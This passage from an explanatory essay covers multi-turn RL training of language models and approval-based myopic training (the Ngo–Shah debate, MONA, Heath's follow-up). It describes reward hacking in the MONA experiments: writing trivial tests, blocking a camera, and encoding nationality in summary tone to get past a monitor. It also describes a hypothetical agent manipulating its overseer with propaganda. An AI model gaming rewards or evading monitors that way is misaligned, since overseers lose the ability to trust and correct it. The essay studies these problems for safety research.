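A different premise in Jain and colleagues' argument supports the myopic choice, namely that whether a program is correct depends on the problem and not on earlier attempts. A fully correct program is therefore a possible response in every state, and it always earns the highest score. Each problem, taken separately, thus meets the constant-maximum condition.

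Even if the premise about which programs exist holds, the model may not be able to work out which one to write. Suppose the problem statement has three equally likely readings, the model has two turns, and it learns nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. Guessing twice succeeds with probability 2/3. If the model first writes a program whose output shows which reading is right, it scores 0 on that turn and then succeeds for certain. A bandit reward favours the guess, just as it favoured the draft over the clarifying question. The problem is milder in COBALT because the model sees a failing test after an unsuccessful attempt, so it learns more than the fact that it failed.

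Earlier turns can also mislead a model. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, so the feedback was sometimes wrong. The accuracy of a COBALT-trained version of Qwen3 8B then fell from 47.0% to 41.4% as it revised its programs. The model could still have written a correct program at every turn, but it abandoned correct programs it had already written. Adding wrong feedback to the training histories reversed the decline.

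Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't recover from every history in one step. They grouped problems by the share of the reference model's series that contained a correct program. COBALT raised the success rate from 2.1% to 7.9% on problems where that share was below a quarter, and from 30.1% to 57.4% where it was between a quarter and a half. The method therefore helps even where recovery is rare, though most of those problems remain unsolved.

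They also prove a bound on how much reward the reduction can lose, without assuming recoverability. The proof requires the trained model to stay close to the one that produced the histories, so that both encounter similar states. If the divergence between the two is at most η in every state, the loss in average reward per turn is at most 2√2(T + 1)√η. Chen and colleagues report a divergence below 0.0005 during training. With η = 0.0005 and T = 3 turns, the bound is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it allows a considerable loss even when the models barely differ.

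### Partial scores and endings

Whether the constant-maximum condition holds also depends on how a run ends, because the absorbing state gives a reward of 0. In Jain and colleagues' version, a correct program gets a reward of 1, any other program gets 0, and the run ends when a program passes the public tests. A correct program therefore has a value of 1 and a failed one has a value of at most γ, so the myopic choice is optimal.

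An imperfect model, however, may write a program that fails the public tests, which leaves it another attempt, or one that passes them but fails the hidden tests, which ends the run. Both programs earn 0, so a bandit reward does not train the model to favor the first.

Partial scores can cause a worse problem. Suppose the reward for each program were the fraction of tests it passed, and a fully correct program ended the run. With γ = 0.9, a program that passes 90% of the tests followed by a correct one would give a return of 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, while a correct program immediately would give 1. A planning agent would put off the correct program for as long as possible. Delaying gives a higher return whenever the fraction passed is above 1 − γ.

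Chen and colleagues use partial scores, and their long-run objective averages them over turns. But their runs continue after a program passes the public tests, and the model can earn the full score again on the next turn. Because the number of turns is fixed, the model gains nothing by delaying.

In training, Chen and colleagues give a program 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for passing at least half, 0 for passing some but fewer than half, and −0.1 for passing none. They add small bonuses for its format and reasoning, and for improving on the best earlier program. The maximum reward is the same in every state because they cap the total at 1, which a correct program in a valid format always reaches. Without the cap, the maximum could vary between states, because the improvement bonus depends on the history.

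They introduced the steps because models trained on the plain fraction learned to keep writing partly correct programs. The training ignored later turns, so delay can't have been the incentive. Partial credit may have rewarded caution instead. A program that reliably passes 80% of the tests scores 0.8, while an attempt that is equally likely to pass all or none averages 0.5. With the steps, ignoring the bonuses, the cautious program scores 0.2 and the all-or-nothing attempt averages 0.45.

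### Keeping the return over all turns

In many tasks, some states offer no perfect response. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot move a box out of a corner. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train language models on Sokoban and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model searches for a product, chooses its options and buys it. They treat each whole response as one action but still optimize the return over all turns.

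A second network, the critic, estimates the value V of each state under the model's current behaviour. The basic credit for a response is

r + γV(s′) − V(s).

This is potential-based shaping with the critic's estimate as the potential, so if the estimate equalled V*, the credit would equal A* on average. Because the estimate is imperfect, the method also adds some of the credit from later turns.

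Li and colleagues compare this with two other algorithms. Token-PPO also has a critic but treats each token as an action. GRPO has no critic and gives every token in a run the same credit, based on how the run's total reward compares with that of other runs on the same task. The table shows average rewards, and "crash" means training collapsed.

| Task and model | Turn-PPO | Token-PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
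| Shop, Qwen2.5 (3B) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Shop, Qwen3 (1.7B) without reasoning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Shop, Qwen3 (1.7B) with reasoning | 0.55 | 0.54 | crash |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 (3B) | 2.29 | 1.93 | crash |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 3.74 | 2.90 | crash |

Turn-PPO did best in every row of the table, by a small margin in the shop and a larger one in Sokoban. Li and colleagues found that γ = 0.99 per turn worked well. All three algorithms reward the outcome of the whole run, so the table compares ways of assigning credit and includes no myopic baseline. A myopic baseline would have little to learn from on Sokoban, because each move before the end receives the same small penalty, even one that traps a box.

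## Training on human approval one step at a time

An agent trained on the return over a whole run learns to take actions that raise its later scores. If one of those scores is wrong, the agent may learn a long plan to obtain it. Some AI safety researchers therefore propose training each action on its own score alone, as if γ were 0. This score, called approval, comes from a human overseer when the agent acts. The overseer bases it on the effects they expect the action to have later. Paul Christiano described agents of this kind in 2014.

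TAMER worked in a similar way, but its trainers taught simple tasks they understood well. The safety proposal concerns agents that could find plans their overseers can't evaluate.

### When approval leads to the long-run optimum

Let M(s,a) be the approval for action a in state s. An agent that always picks the action with the highest approval is optimal in the long run if, in every state, the actions with the highest M are also those with the highest Q*. The overseer's scores don't have to equal Q*. In the two-state example, giving waiting a score of 1 and taking a score of 0 works as well as giving them 4.5 and 2.

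The agent can do badly if the overseer's forecast is wrong. Suppose the overseer believes that waiting reaches state 2 only one time in three and otherwise ends the task with no reward. They value waiting at 0.9 × 5/3 = 1.5 and approve of taking, which is worth 2. The agent then gets 2 instead of the 4.5 it could have had by waiting. An agent trained on the actual rewards would have discovered that waiting is better.

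Sometimes the designer wants this to happen. Suppose the reward of 5 comes from a faulty sensor that counts the same parcel several times. The overseer doesn't need to detect the fault to keep the agent from exploiting it. An overseer who doesn't know about it sees no reason to wait, so the agent takes the legitimate reward of 2.

### Turning approval into an ordinary reward

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that this kind of training has a significant cost and no clear safety benefit. One of his arguments is that any approval function can be converted into a reward for an agent that plans ahead:

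R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′,a′).

If the optimal action values under R are equal to M, the value of the next state is the highest approval score of any action there. The Bellman equation adds γ times this value to R, which cancels the term that R subtracts and leaves M(s,a), so M solves the equation. With γ below 1 and bounded scores, there is only one solution, so M must be the optimal action value under R. An agent that maximises the long-run return of R therefore prefers the same actions as an agent that maximises M one step at a time. If the task can end, M must be 0 in the absorbing state.

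The table applies the conversion to the two-state example, with M = Q* and γ = 0.9.

| State | Action | Approval M | γ × highest M in next state | Converted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | wait | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | collect | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | leave | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column contains the original rewards, because the conversion is the Bellman equation solved for the reward. If the overseer uses A* instead, the highest approval is 0 in every state, so the conversion leaves the approvals unchanged.

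Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, accepted the equivalence for perfect feedback, at least when there are few enough actions to find the maximum. But he saw no reason to convert approval into rewards, because approval already identifies which actions deserve credit. After the conversion, the agent has to work this out again from a stream of rewards.

The conversion also works for any table of scores, including random numbers, so it isn't evidence that people who give rewards and people who give approval would train similar agents. Whether they would depends on the scores they actually give.

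### Who predicts the consequences

Ngo's main practical objection to training on approval is that the overseer must predict what each action will lead to. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could learn from a simple reward for winning. Training it on approval would have required someone to judge every move, which Ngo thinks would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

He gives the example of an agent that sends an email. With long-run training, a supervisor who can't tell whether the email is good can give it a reward of 0 and wait for the reply. If the reply is favourable, the supervisor rewards the agent then, and the algorithm passes some of the credit back to the email. With approval-based training, the supervisor has to rate the email before the reply arrives.

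Shah agreed that this is a serious handicap if people can specify rewards correctly, but he doubted that they can. Some consequences also take decades to appear, so somebody has to predict them under either method. Ngo accepted this for plans that last years, but he thought that many consequences are visible within minutes and that ignoring them wastes information.

A compromise is to have the overseer score each action separately after the run finishes. The algorithm still credits each action only with its own score, but the overseer has seen the whole run. Ngo calls this semi-myopia. It makes scoring easier, but if the agent's later actions mislead the overseer, the overseer may also give its earlier actions too much approval.

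### Whether errors in approval do less harm

Shah's main argument for approval is that small errors in a reward function can make catastrophic behaviour optimal, while small errors in approval probably won't. He cites a simulated racing boat that earned points by going in circles instead of finishing the race. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

We can test the claim on the variant of the two-state example in which taking gives a reward of 5 and is therefore better than waiting. Suppose someone wrongly scores collecting at 8 instead of 5. The table shows how the agent then values its two options in state 1.

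| Training | Take | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run, correct rewards | 5 | 4.5 | take |
| Long-run, collecting scored 8 | 5 | 7.2 | wait |
| Approval, each action judged independently | 5 | 4.5 | take |
| Approval computed from the score of 8 | 5 | 7.2 | wait |

With long-run training, the error changes the agent's choice in state 1, because waiting now seems to be worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The agent loses only 0.5, but it would lose much more if collecting had a true reward of −20 and someone still scored it 8, because waiting and then collecting would be worth −18.

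If the overseer judges approval independently, the wrong score matters only in state 2, and the agent never goes there from state 1. But if the overseer uses the score of 8 to work out how much to approve of waiting, they make the same mistake as the planning agent.

Ngo's conversion still holds when the approval contains an error. Applied to the independent judgments, it gives waiting a reward of 4.5 − 0.9 × 8 = −2.7, which cancels the inflated score for collecting. The planning agent then values waiting at 4.5 and takes. But a person who gave rewards directly would score waiting 0, since nothing good or bad happens at that step. People make different mistakes when they give approval than when they give rewards, so the two kinds of feedback can lead to different behaviour.

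Approval has no advantage over rewards in the worst case. If every approval score is within ε of Q*, an agent that maximizes approval at each step loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in total, by the same argument as for an approximate potential. If every reward is within ε of the correct one, the return of each policy changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), so an agent that plans ahead also loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Approval scores are arguably harder to give as accurately as rewards, because each score estimates a total over many steps.

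The advantage of training on approval one step at a time is that an inflated approval score affects the agent's choice only in the state where it occurs, while an inflated reward attracts a planning agent from every state that leads to it. Ngo replied that it makes little sense to measure an error by the number of states it affects, because one mistaken belief can distort the overseer's judgment in many states. The last row of the table shows an example.

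He also argued that approval could encourage the same dangerous behaviour as rewards. Suppose a supervisor wants an agent to collect berries and approves of whatever will lead to more berries. The agent then learns to acquire resources and power, as it would if it were rewarded for each berry. Shah answered that the supervisor would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo replied that a supervisor who gives rewards could also penalise the attempt.

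Shah and Ngo eventually agreed that their disagreement was about whether people can judge an action without estimating how good its consequences will be. Shah thinks they can. Most people reject killing one person to save five with the victim's organs, and he doubts that they reach this view by comparing outcomes. If approval comes from such judgments, a mistake about a distant outcome needn't affect how people judge earlier actions. Ngo expects that overseers who want a highly capable agent will have to predict outcomes, so their mistakes will affect those judgments.

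### Misleading an overseer who looks ahead

Ngo gives another example, in which the problem arises because the supervisor looks ahead. An agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor imagines how the book will continue. If they imagine it accurately enough, the propaganda influences them, and they give the first paragraph a higher score. The agent then benefits from a multi-step plan, even though each score covers only one step.

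The obvious reply is that nobody can imagine a whole book in that much detail. Ngo answers that a supervisor with such vague forecasts couldn't train a capable agent either. To approve of a particular bolt for a rocket, the supervisor would have to know months ahead how the agent would use it. He thinks it unlikely that forecasts could be detailed enough for building rockets but too vague to contain propaganda.

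This assumes the supervisor has to predict the agent's later actions in detail. An engineer might instead approve of the bolt because it matches a design the agent has explained and other engineers have checked. The engineer would still need to understand the plan, but wouldn't have to invent it or imagine every later step.

### One-step training and one-step thinking

Ngo and Shah agree that an agent trained one step at a time may still plan ahead. If the overseer's approval reflects long-run consequences, the agent can predict it better by working out those consequences itself. In state 1 of the original example, one agent might wait because it has learned that waiting gets approval, and another because it has worked out that waiting leads to the reward of 5. Both get the same score, so the training doesn't favour either way of thinking.

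One-step training removes one incentive to plan. If an agent can tamper with its scores in certain states, long-run training rewards it for reaching those states. One-step training may reward the tampering itself, but not the steps that led to it. Ngo accepts this difference but doubts that it matters much. He thinks that, with basic precautions, an agent is very unlikely to find a way to alter its training code by chance. An agent that found one would probably have already intended to, and he doesn't expect one-step training to do much to prevent such intentions.

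### A training method based on approval

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the proposal into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. Shah is the paper's senior author.

The method is a response to reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps that achieve nothing on their own, such as blocking a camera and then doing something the camera would have recorded. They expect these hacks to be harder to detect than single-step ones, because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations that no human understands.

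In each state, a MONA agent chooses the action that maximises

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a),

where r_I is the ordinary immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. If r_A equals the continuation value γE[V*(s′)], the sum is Q*(s,a), and the agent is optimal in the original task.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if r_A is based on how well a human expert would do from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose the expert in the two-state example always waits and then leaves, for a return of 0.9. The expert would get only 1 in state 2, so waiting scores 0.9 and the agent takes the reward of 2 instead, which is better than the expert's return but worse than the optimum of 4.5. If the overseer then noticed that the trained agent would collect the 5 in state 2, they would score waiting at 4.5, and another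 round of training would reach the optimum.

A further theorem shows that a MONA agent, when choosing an action, has an incentive to control the resulting state and the score for that action, but no later states or scores. It may still try to make the action look better to the overseer than it is, but it has no incentive to prepare a trick that would raise its score several steps later.

### Easy tests, loan applications and a blocked camera

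Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments designed to make multi-step hacks possible. In the first two, they trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash with both methods on the same scores. Ordinary training passed later rewards back to the first step, while MONA treated each step separately.

In the first environment, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program that should pass them. A second language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but it isn't instructed to check whether they cover the whole problem. The tests' score has a weight of 0.1, and the program's score is mainly the fraction of those tests it passes.

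For example, suppose thorough tests score 0.09 and trivial ones 0.08, while the program passes 70% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total is 1.08, against 0.79 for the thorough ones. MONA favours the thorough tests because it compares only the scores for the tests themselves, 0.09 and 0.08.

The results matched this reasoning. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training led the model to write easy tests and get a high measured reward, but its programs did poorly on separate tests that it had not written. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs did better on those tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, and they think this affected how it explored and learned.

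On the podcast AXRP in June 2025, Filan asked David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, why MONA didn't produce easy tests too, since an easy test can be perfectly correct. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the scoring model also gave higher scores to more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. If both kinds of test had scored the same, a myopic agent could have chosen either, and its initial habits would have decided which. Lindner considers the scoring model a fair stand-in for a human, who would also find trivial tests strange without knowing exactly what was wrong with them.

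In the second environment, the model must summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accept or reject it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct answer, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

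Ordinary training exceeded this limit, although the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, such as by describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and with suspicion for an English one. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced the model's performance. MONA scored about 0.4, and the same change made no difference to its score.

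Farquhar and colleagues first concluded that the model had learned to evade the monitor. They later discovered that in one experiment they had accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were almost the same. They now suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so it found a hidden way to use nationality even without pressure from a monitor.

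The third environment is a four-by-four grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and a penalty of 0.01 for every other step. The run ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The researchers based approval on the value of each state under a policy that behaves as intended, and sometimes added random noise.

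Experiments in this environment varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. An agent that optimised one step ahead didn't learn to block the camera, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the one-step agent performed the task less reliably, but some longer horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

In a further test with neural networks, agents given ordinary training learned the hack in two of three runs. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to a policy that always hacked, and the policy learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as MONA had needed from scratch. MONA can therefore correct an agent that already hacks, as well as keep an agent from discovering the hack.

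### What the method gives up

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the model sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. A penalty for long programs, separate from MONA, discouraged this.

Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough that an overseer can evaluate each one and no single step can do unacceptable harm. This may severely restrict a very capable agent, and nobody knows how small the steps would need to be.

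An agent trained this way also won't learn good plans that its overseers can't appreciate. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move. In January 2025 they advised against using it for the systems of the time, which they considered too weak for the safety benefit to outweigh the drawbacks.

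An agent trained this way could still carry out a multi-step hack, because it has acquired goals that its training didn't reward or because it reaches the beginning of a hack by accident. Shorter horizons also aren't always safer or less rewarding. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead gets the best possible total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

### When approval depends on what happens

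The overseer must predict an action's consequences without observing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on observed consequences instead. In the loan environment, they gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used that decision's score as the approval for the summary.

The hack came back, with the model again hinting at nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to the hints and made more decisions that scored well. The optimisation was as myopic as before, since each summary still received only its own score. But the approval now included the later reward, as it did when we computed the approval for waiting from the wrong score of 8.

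Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval roughly by safety. The safest is for overseers to approve only of actions that would help them finish the task themselves. The experiments used a less restrictive version, in which the overseer predicts how useful an action will be if the agent continues. Asking a prediction market is riskier, because traders might notice the hidden hints and predict a high score without mentioning that it is undeserved. The least safe is for the overseer to run the whole task, observe the final reward and credit each action accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

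CollabLLM's simulated conversations are closer to the risky end because they would reward a reply that sets up a later trick, if the trick works on the simulated user.

### Learning the overseer's approval

In the camera environment, the approval came from a policy already known to behave well, which a real overseer wouldn't have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this approval with approval learned from examples. He also recalculated the original contrast from data the MONA team had released, without repeating their full training runs.

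One learned model predicts how likely an action is to lead to the intended behaviour, and another predicts how likely it is to lead to the hack. The approval is the first prediction minus the second. The table compares the results of the best agent trained this way with the original results.

| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
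| MONA, approval from a known good policy | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it rarely completed the task either. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents, and most settings had only one run. An agent that has barely learned to push one box can't carry out a plan that requires pushing two, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath makes the same point and suggests that longer training could improve the agent's performance or lead it to hack.

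The set-up also gives the overseer an advantage, because one of the two models learned from examples of the hack and could penalise actions that led there. MONA should not need this advantage, since it is meant for cases in which nobody can recognise the hack.

Heath varied the noise and accuracy of the approval but left approval based on simulated or actual outcomes to future work, so his experiments don't show how safety changes as approval depends more on outcomes. The main evidence on that question is still the loan experiment, in which a fixed copy of the model was enough to bring the hack back.
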